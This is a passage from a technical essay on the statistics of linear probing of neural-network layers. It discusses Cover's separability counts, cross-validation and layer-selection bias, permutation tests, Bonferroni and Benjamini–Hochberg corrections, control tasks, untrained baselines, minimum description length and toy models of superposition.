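Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the share of dichotomies that are separable. This share equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. It is 100% when n ≤ d and 50% at n = 2d. In wide layers, the share falls abruptly around n = 2d. With d = 4,096, Orhan's normal approximation gives 98% at 8,000 examples and 1% at 8,400.

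With 1,000 examples and a width of 4,096, a linear probe can fit all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. If a count used training accuracy, every property on any list would pass at every layer, even if the researcher had assigned the labels at random. With 8,192 examples, a probe can still fit half of all random labellings perfectly. For the rest, it can almost certainly reach a training accuracy of 95% by ignoring 400 examples and separating the other 7,792.

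Training accuracy falls slowly after that. A least-squares probe fitted to random labels on 40,960 examples, ten per dimension, still gets about 63% of its training examples right. (If the activation vectors span fewer than d dimensions, the smaller number takes the place of d in all of this.)

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also worked out how often the training examples determine the category of a new vector. A new vector is ambiguous if two hyperplanes both fit the training set but put the vector in different categories. When random labels happen to be separable, nearly every new vector is ambiguous at n = 2d, and about half are at n = 3d. Cover pointed out that this analysis ignores that vectors of the same category tend to cluster and that training methods tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap, both of which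 help in practice. Probes for real properties can therefore work with far fewer examples than dimensions.

### What held-out data repairs

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained such a probe on only 100 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B had answered 42 of them with a clarifying question and 58 in some other way. The probe used the 8,192 numbers in the activation vector just before the reply began to predict which kind of reply the model gave. Training accuracy would have been uninformative here, so Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, was 63% at the first layer and between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76.

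Held-out data removes the advantage a probe gains from fitting its own training examples, but only if the test examples are really new. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones, then tested them on questions rewritten in other styles. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was 0.727 when the test set included rewritten versions of training questions, and 0.685 on questions that had not appeared in training in any style.

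A probe can also score well on held-out data by reading a property other than the intended one. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32. But the three kinds of problem differed in format, and the format explained all of the separation. The training and test examples shared this flaw, so no way of splitting them could have exposed it. Jalal-Kamali checked for a similar problem by training a probe on a much smaller model that had not written any of the replies. That probe reached 72%, presumably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others, so 72% is a better baseline than 50% for the large model's 87%.

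### Many properties and many layers

Even with a clean test set, some meaningless properties will pass the threshold by luck. A probe that guesses on 200 balanced test items scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. It will reach a 60% threshold, or 120 right answers, about 0.3% of the time. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a threshold this low, defining the onset of a property as the first layer at which a probe reaches 60%.

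Among 1,000 meaningless properties, about 3 would pass at any one layer. But a researcher might test 32 layers and count a property if it passes at any of them. If the layers were independent, each meaningless property would then have a 1 − 0.997³² chance of passing, or about 9%, and about 90 would be counted. If the researcher instead chose one layer for the whole list, even the layer where the most properties pass would typically have only about 7.

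Layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the vector it receives. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the partial correlations for each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015. Probes on neighbouring layers will therefore often get the same test items right or wrong by chance, and the number of false passes should be between 3 and 90.

A strict threshold excludes meaningless properties but can admit those whose true accuracy is just below it. No guessing probe will reach 90% on 200 test items, but a probe with a true accuracy of 88% will do so about 22% of the time, and more often if the researcher keeps its best layer. With 2,000 items, the 22% falls to about 0.3%. A probe with a true accuracy of 92% can also miss the threshold, scoring below 90% about one time in eight on 200 items. Keeping the best layer always raises the count, but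 at a fixed layer, whether the count is too high or too low depends on how many properties lie just below the threshold and how many just above.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and measure accuracy on test data that played no part in the choice. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared this with choosing the layer on the test data, using networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Across 36 combinations of dataset, model and trained or random weights, choosing on validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. A middle layer's apparent advantage over the output layer became a deficit in 9 combinations and survived in 11. A peak in the middle layers can therefore come entirely from how the researcher picked the layer.

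The method of choosing a layer can also change a comparison between conditions. Mishra and colleagues measured how much their probes' performance dropped when the questions changed style. The average drop was 0.095 when they picked the best layer for each style on the test questions, 0.080 with the best single layer for all styles, and 0.160 with a layer chosen on textbook-style questions alone.

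When data are scarce, nested cross-validation avoids setting aside a fixed validation set. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains, an inner loop makes all the choices, such as the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights, and an outer loop scores the result on data that the inner loop never used. The outer score therefore measures the whole procedure, including those choices. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method on 444 programming tasks with 50 different splits. The inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the rest. The "best layer" was therefore quite uncertain, although nearby layers scored about the same.

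A simpler option is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picked one of 32 layers this way and then used it on separate evaluation sets.

Selection doesn't always cause much bias. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ordinary and nested cross-validation for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher than the nested score for one model and 0.026 lower for another. However, the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring number, so there was little room for chance to inflate its score.

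### Permutation tests and corrections

A permutation test measures how well a probing procedure scores when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the entire procedure, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the labels have no connection to the activations, the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%, provided the test covers the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. Mishra and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, close to chance, but reached 0.622 at the best layers. With 200 test items, 0.622 is about three standard deviations above chance, which would be surprising for one layer chosen in advance but much less so for the best of many.

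Researchers can correct for choosing the best of several layers by recording the best score across all layers in each run with shuffled labels, then comparing the real best score with those scores. This comparison allows for the similarity between neighbouring layers because the shuffled runs use the same activations as the real one.

Testing many properties requires a further correction. The standard warning comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that tested many small brain regions without correction found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the paper tests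 whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the sentence's sentiment, and several have p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 properties and an overall rate of 5%, each property needs p ≤ 0.00005. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can produce is 1/(B + 1), so each property needs at least 19,999 shuffles. Jalal-Kamali's 200 shuffles can produce a p-value no smaller than about 0.005. That is low enough for 10 tests, but the study's 20 layers require 0.0025. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for that result, because many consecutive layers have similarly high accuracy.

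Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false pass, which is stricter than most counts need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false passes among the accepted properties, which seems more useful for estimating a count. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and accepts the first k properties. Suppose 200 of 1,000 properties are clearly readable and 800 are meaningless. Accepting every property with a p-value below 0.05 gives a count of about 240, of which 40 are false. Benjamini–Hochberg gives about 208, of which 8 are false.

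Passing a permutation test shows only that a probe beats chance. With 10,000 test items, a probe that scores 53% passes easily, but few people would call that property readable, so counts also need an accuracy threshold. Permutation tests don't detect confounds either. The reasoning-mode probes that were really reading format had p < 0.0002 after 5,000 shuffles, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to format along with everything else. Shuffling also leaves the network unchanged, so other controls are needed to show whether training the network made any difference.

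Even cross-validation is unreliable on very small datasets. In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) simulated laboratories that each collected 20 samples for a task on which the true accuracy was about 90%. Some laboratories got around 85% and others more than 95%. The researchers also found that for any one small sample, the scores from shuffled labels may centre on a value other than 50%, which they warn produces false positives. The risk is greatest when a score is compared with 50%. A permutation test compares it with the shuffled-label scores instead, so the test's guarantee on false positives still holds on average over samples, provided that the items are independent or the shuffling keeps related items together.

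### Readable properties that small datasets hide

Too little training data lowers a count. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the two classes of a property differ along one direction of a layer, and every one of the d dimensions also contains random variation of equal size. Let the distance from each class average to the midpoint be 1.645 standard deviations, so that the best possible probe is right 95% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know the direction can estimate it from the difference between the two class averages in n training examples. The estimate picks up a little noise from every dimension, and with d = 4,096 the noise adds up:

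| Training examples | Expected held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

With a threshold of 90%, the property would fail at 1,000 examples and pass at about 2,300, with no change in the network. These numbers are only illustrative, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. But if many properties behaved this way, the count would jump as the dataset grew. Rare properties are affected most, because a corpus contains few positive examples of them.

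This makes counts from different datasets hard to compare. Datasets in common probing collections ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, according to *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to calculate how much data is enough. The method first compares two probes in a small pilot study. It halves the difference between their accuracies, then uses a bound from learning theory to find a training set large enough to keep each probe within that margin of its best possible accuracy. For a layer of width 4,096 and a margin of 5 points, the method gives 40,000 examples.

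That calculation mistakenly takes the number of possible probes to be 2³² × 4,097. Each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, so there are 2^(32 × 4,097) possible probes. With the correct number, the same bound requires about 73 million examples, far more than anyone needs in practice. The recommended number of examples also varied widely with the size of the pilot, from 158,000 to 4.6 million for one comparison.

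Their simulations are more useful than the bound and do not depend on it. They checked how often a dataset of a given size would reveal a real difference between two probes, and aimed for at least 80% of the time. 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to tell BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, where the gap was roughly 9 to 15 points. BERT and GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, differed by only 1 to 5 points on the tense task, and telling them apart took 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples.

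In modern models, a probe's score can rise steeply with more training data. *Before the Choice* (2026) probed activation vectors with 5,376 dimensions, and the score on one control task rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. With further training data, it reached 0.886 on families of cases that the probe had not seen. A researcher who had stopped at 218 cases might well have concluded that the information was missing. Repeating a count with a quarter of the training data, and again with half, would show whether the count has levelled off. If it is still rising, the full-data count probably understates what the layer holds.

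### Layers of different width

The residual stream has the same width throughout a transformer, so differences in width don't affect a depth profile of it. They can affect comparisons between models, between layers of an image classifier, or between one token's vector and several joined together. A probe on a wider layer has more weights and can fit more random labellings, so it tends to score better on training data. With a fixed training set, it also picks up more noise, which can lower its score on test data. In the simple model above, with 1,000 examples, a probe for the same property scores 92% on a layer of width 1,024 and 79% on one of width 8,192, although the best possible probe would reach 95% on both.

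With unlimited data the noise problem disappears, but wider layers may still allow more properties to be read. A researcher who wants to know what information is available to the next layer should not correct for width, because the next layer can use all the dimensions. A correction makes sense when comparing how efficiently two layers arrange their information.

Projecting two layers to the same number of dimensions is one way to correct for a difference in width. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) builds a measure called *manifold capacity* on this idea. It treats each class of inputs as a cloud of activation vectors, divides the classes at random into two groups, and projects the clouds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until no hyperplane can separate the groups. The capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions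 needed to separate the groups. If each cloud is a single point, Cover's theorem puts the capacity at about 2, and larger clouds can only lower it. Researchers can use capacity to compare layers of different width because it depends on the dimensions needed rather than the dimensions available. But it describes random groupings of classes, so it cannot replace a count of named properties.

Projection makes named properties harder to read. Reducing 8,192 dimensions to 1,024 random ones keeps, on average, an eighth of the squared distance between two class averages. In the simple model, this lowers the best possible accuracy from 95% to 72%. A layer that was already 1,024 wide would keep its 95%, so a comparison meant to be fair would favour the narrow layer. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, often does better, but a property can lie in the directions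 it discards. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined the vectors of three tokens into one of 10,752 dimensions and reduced it to 128, which kept 52.7% of the variance at layer 22.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, limits how much noise the probe can fit without removing any dimensions. The best penalty depends on a layer's width and the size of its activations, so researchers should choose it separately for each layer using validation data. Regularisation cannot make up for a shortage of examples. Jalal-Kamali fitted a regularised direction to each half of the 100 prompts, and also took the plain difference between class averages. Both methods separated the other half about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. But the two regularised directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the two plain differences. A regularised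 probe can therefore be accurate enough for its property to be counted while its direction still depends heavily on which examples were in the training set.

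## Control experiments: how much the probe itself can learn

A probe can score well on new inputs even if the network hasn't computed the property. Suppose the property is part of speech and the layer makes each token's word easy to identify. The probe can learn a dictionary in which "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, then apply it to test sentences that contain the same words. Held-out data doesn't expose this, because the dictionary also works on new sentences. An ordinary permutation test doesn't expose it either, because shuffling the labels token by token leaves no dictionary to learn. The shuffled runs therefore score near chance, and the real run looks good by comparison.

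### A control task for parts of speech

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a task that a probe can solve only by learning such a dictionary. The real task was to give each word in a collection of parsed English text one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They made the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the collection.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using the real frequencies of the tags, and keep it fixed.
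3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same type of probe on the same activation vectors with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

If the control task randomly assigns "dog" the adverb tag, "dog" keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can at best memorize the tags of words seen in training and guess the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

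Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the dominance of transformers:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes would pass a 95% threshold, although they differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Even the plain linear probe got 71% of the control task right by learning arbitrary tags, which was presumably easier because a few common words make up much of any text.

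A rank limit restricts the linear probe to ten weighted sums of the activations. This lowered its score by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control task, so the real tags seem to need few directions, while an arbitrary assignment of tags to words benefits from many.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity when its strength was well chosen. On a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. With weight decay, it scored 90.5% on the real task and 84.3% on the control. Cutting the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400 raised selectivity for parts of speech, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise random ones. On the harder task, this also greatly reduced accuracy on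 the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs or hidden units during training, was the most popular way to limit what probes could learn at the time, but it did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information I(T; R), the number of bits that a representation R gives about a label T. This equals H(T), the uncertainty about the label before seeing R, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can observe the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's cross-entropy (its average log loss on new data) can never be lower. Therefore

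I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's cross-entropy.

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A better probe narrows the gap, and a deliberately weak probe underestimates the information.

They also objected to the control task. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" is a noun or a verb), but in the control task each word has exactly one tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. Probes that memorise badly therefore score higher on selectivity, even though remembering facts about individual words is a large part of knowing a language.

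Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a probe's errors. Hewitt and Liang found that their probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. They suspected it was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction the network had not made. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the stronger probe was more accurate overall, so the weaker one would misrepresent the layer more often.

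The information argument implies that if the vectors preserve the whole text, a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence and conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how *easy* information is to extract. Their argument is therefore strong against using a weak probe to estimate how much information a layer contains, but much weaker against a decodability count, which is meant to measure ease of extraction.

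An alternative to a control task is to keep the real labels and degrade the representation. A control function does this by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, and the *gain* is the information about the labels that this loses. In one study of English parts of speech, the uncertainty about the label was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors, and 0.39 bits with fixed vectors from an older method, fastText, for a gain of 0.16 bits. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, because the contextual vector already determines the word, so even these carefully tuned probes were some way from perfect.

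Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They rewrote a probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL divergence.

A low loss can thus come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities well, the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. Selectivity measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy estimates I(T; R) up to a constant. The error in this estimate is the KL divergence on the real task minus that on the control task. The error in the estimated gain has the same form, so Zhu and Rudzicz call the two methods equivalent.

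Their experiments support this less well than they suggest. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this close agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlate about as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). A more natural reading is that all these criteria often favour different probes.

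### Control accuracy also depends on the layer

The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task they are not, because each word determines its control tag and a probe can identify the word from the vector. A layer that makes words easier to identify should therefore make the control task easier too.

Control accuracy depends on the network being probed as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained network to 35.8% on the random one, and a hidden-layer probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

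They also tested a method with no separate classifier, in which they trained a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors so that GPT-2 would give the answer as its next token. This method looked like the worst one on the control task because it had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it looked like the best one in the random network test because it learned almost nothing about the real tags there, scoring 13.1% when always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%.

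Selectivity can change between layers because word identity becomes harder to read. ELMo's second layer had lower part-of-speech accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy would not show that it represents parts of speech better. In larger language models, linear probes identify the current token worst around the middle of the network, so control accuracy should dip there too. Selectivity could then peak in the middle even if accuracy on every real property were the same at every layer.

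Control tasks are harder to design for properties of whole sentences, such as whether a statement is true. Most sentences occur only once, so the researcher has to assign the random labels to something that recurs in both the training and test data, such as a topic or a template.

### Untrained networks

A different baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with an untrained one. According to Hewitt and Liang, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes on an untrained recurrent network tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on a trained one. Probes on the trained network were clearly more accurate only when both sets of probes had less training data. Hewitt and Liang's own probes reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two layers.

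These scores are less surprising given how well word identity alone predicts the labels. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) labelled 86% of English tokens correctly using only a lookup table built from the training labels. A random network preserves much of each word's identity and mixes in some information about its neighbours, which helps with ambiguous words. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough random layer can even make combinations of features linearly readable.

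Subtracting the untrained score therefore estimates how much training changed a property's readability, not how readable the property is. The difference for ELMo's first layer is only 0.9 points, which is a good reason not to credit training with making part of speech readable. But a linear probe still reads part of speech from that layer with 97.2% accuracy, so the small difference would be a poor reason to drop it from a count of what later layers can use. Differences near 100% can also look smaller than they are, and here training removed about a quarter of the errors.

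Subtracting an untrained layer's count from a trained layer's count gives only the net change. If 60 properties pass in the trained layer and 50 in the untrained one, training may have added 10, or added 30 and removed 20. Comparing the two lists property by property would show which happened.

The baseline also depends on what the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that add context, which gave a baseline of 96.3%. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and a linear probe on the result got 38.8% of parts of speech right, against 89.6% for the trained model. The trained word vectors probably explain much of the gap between the two baselines, though the networks, datasets and probe training differed too. Researchers can also shuffle the trained weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, as in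 the LLaMA experiment covered under "Counts over arbitrary groupings of the inputs". The baseline can also be a different trained network, like the smaller model that Jalal-Kamali probed.

### Description length

Control tasks and untrained networks both involve comparing two accuracies. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. With K equally likely labels, sending n of them directly takes n log₂ K bits. A probe shortens the message because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

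The *online code* accounts for the probe's complexity without sending any weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels directly. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next, larger block. They retrain after each block until all the labels have been sent. The code is longer for a property that a probe needs thousands of examples to learn than for one it learns from a few, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

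A *variational code* sends the probe's weights explicitly, at lower precision where precision matters less. Training for the shortest total message also removes unnecessary units from the probe. The probes started with hidden layers of up to 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe for real part-of-speech tags kept 55 and 35 units in its last two layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

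On ELMo's embedding layer, before any context is added, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), but the control task's online code was much longer, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. On the first contextual layer, the code was 96,000 bits long for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the real task had the shorter code in all ten.

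They also compared trained ELMo with a partly random copy on seven language tasks. The trained version had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons across tasks, layers and types of code. The exception was the variational code for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) on the second layer.

### Three counts from one layer

The following invented example uses probes on one layer to test for five yes-or-no properties of words. Each property has 10,000 balanced labels, which would take 10,000 bits to send directly. The online code sends 100 labels directly, the next 900 with a probe trained on the first 100, and the last 9,000 with a probe trained on the first 1,000. For simplicity, each probe gives its chosen answer a probability equal to its accuracy. The control task uses 10,000 examples.

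| Property | Accuracy, 100 examples | Accuracy, 1,000 examples | Accuracy, 10,000 examples | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 85% | 93% | 96% | 70% | 26 | 3,900 |
| Past tense | 93% | 97% | 98% | 92% | 6 | 2,200 |
| Latin origin | 60% | 75% | 93% | 85% | 8 | 8,300 |
| Subject of the sentence | 58% | 76% | 92% | 68% | 24 | 8,100 |
| Inside a quotation | 72% | 84% | 88% | 60% | 28 | 6,600 |
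| **Number that pass** | | | **4** | | **3** | **2** |

To pass, a property needs at least 90% accuracy with 10,000 examples, at least 20 points of selectivity, and a code no longer than 5,000 bits. Only "plural" meets all three criteria. "Past tense" is the easiest of the five properties to learn, but it fails on selectivity because its dataset contains few distinct verbs, which makes random labels easy to memorise. "Inside a quotation" has the highest selectivity but falls just short on accuracy.

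Counting properties by description length also requires a threshold, and more properties can pass it when the dataset is larger, because the extra bits needed while the probe is learning are spread over more labels. Suppose the researcher collects 100,000 labels per property and sends the extra 90,000 using the probes trained on 10,000. "Latin origin" and "subject of the sentence" would then need about 41% and 44% of the bits required to send their labels directly, so the count would rise from two to four.

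### Accuracy against probe complexity

A researcher can train many probes of different complexity, rather than choosing one, and plot their accuracy against their complexity. Pimentel and colleagues call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes for a representation form a curve, and the area under it, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarises the trade-off in one number.

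The curve requires a measure of each probe's complexity. For linear probes, this was the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For probes with hidden layers, it was accuracy on the training set after the labels were shuffled token by token. This accuracy measures the probe's capacity to memorize labels, which Cover's theorem gives exactly for two-class linear probes.

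Considering only the simplest probes produces odd results. Under a tight limit on the probe's nuclear norm, the best representation for parts of speech was a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary word and encodes only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to show what BERT had learned.

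When the task was instead to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. A count of mostly word-level properties could therefore make a simple word representation look as rich as a language model.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use a similar *loss-capacity curve*, which plots a probe's test loss against its capacity. Their *explicitness* score is

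E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

Here κ is capacity, ℓ_base is the loss from guessing, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss possible. A is the area between the curve and the representation's own lowest loss, up to the capacity at which the curve reaches that loss. E is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best. For example, suppose ℓ_base is 1 and capacities of 0, 1 and 2 give losses of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The area is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3, the denominator is 1, and E is 0.7.

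A high score doesn't mean that a property is readable. When Eastwood and colleagues ran tests on photographs of a robot arm, labels with added noise scored 0.99, because a linear probe extracted almost all the information that the noise had left. They therefore report the lowest loss reached by a probe of any capacity as a separate score.

Explicitness also rises with width, partly because a linear probe on a wider layer has more weights. Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, scored 0.72 with 10 dimensions and 0.93 with 500, although both contained nearly all the information. Even raw pixels scored higher than a 10-dimensional learned code. Still, explicitness correlated strongly with the performance of linear probes on new tasks (0.96 across 30 representations).

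### When the output already contains the answer

A linear probe can pass all these controls and still only recover information that is already available from the network's output. In 2026, researchers examined this in linear probes that predict the quality of a language model's decisions from its activations. A model's next-token predictions are usually worse when its confidence is low, so a probe can do well by reading confidence, which is available from the output probabilities without a probe. Controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models.

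The remaining correlation was more than noise. In the smallest GPT-2, the probe's score still had a correlation of 0.29 with decision quality after this control, compared with an average of 0.014 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The correlation fell to 0.14 after also controlling for what a separate predictor could read from the final layer. The signal was of some practical use in question answering, where a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed.

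A linear probe might be able to read "the next prediction is wrong", "the next word is rare" and "the sentence could continue in many ways" because each is related to the model's confidence. Controlling for confidence would show whether to count them as three properties. A property that disappears under this control is still linearly readable, so removing it makes sense only if the count is meant to measure how many separate properties are readable.

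The same research shows why an untrained network is not always the right starting point for measuring what training did. A model can gain a signal during training and then lose it, and comparing only the untrained and final networks would miss this. Pythia is a family of models trained on nearly the same data with the same general recipe. In its 1.4-billion-parameter model, the confidence-controlled correlation fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 at the end, even though the model got better at predicting text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation dipped partway through training, then recovered and finished at 0.25.

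A stronger probe, with a hidden layer and careful tuning, did not restore the signal in the larger model. It raised the score on separate test data from 0.13 to 0.17, still below the 0.21 that the researchers treat as the minimum for a healthy signal.

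## Experiments in which the number of features or the width is known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model. If probes can read 96 properties from a layer, those could be most of what the layer holds or a tiny fraction of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the features themselves, so that they know how many exist, how wide the layer is and which features are active in each input. They can then check which features a count misses, and whether a successful probe reads the intended feature or another that usually occurs with it. In other experiments, researchers know only some of the relevant facts, such as the width of a layer or the position on a game board that a network has to track.

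### Toy models of superposition

Much of the current thinking about superposition goes back to small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each input had n features. A feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the n values x into m dimensions and then tried to reconstruct them:

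h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training minimised the squared error on each feature multiplied by an importance weight, which favoured storing the features with larger weights.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

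In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues counted stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the columns of W. A column's squared length was close to 1 if the network stored the feature and close to 0 if it didn't. Over a wide range of sparsity the total stayed near 60, or two features per dimension, because opposite pairs worked so well. They also calculated each feature's share of a dimension:

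Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / the sum over all features j of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. In an opposite pair the share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5. The shares add up to roughly the width of the layer, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that when they use up the width completely, the features must split into separate groups with a regular geometry.

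Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The output for an absent feature j is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ), which should be zero. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bⱼ also removes small positive interference. Serious errors therefore need several active features. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, each neighbour of feature 1 adds 0.31 to feature 1's score when active with value 1. If only the two neighbours are active, both with value 1, the activation vector is the same as if only feature 1 were active, with value 0.62, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

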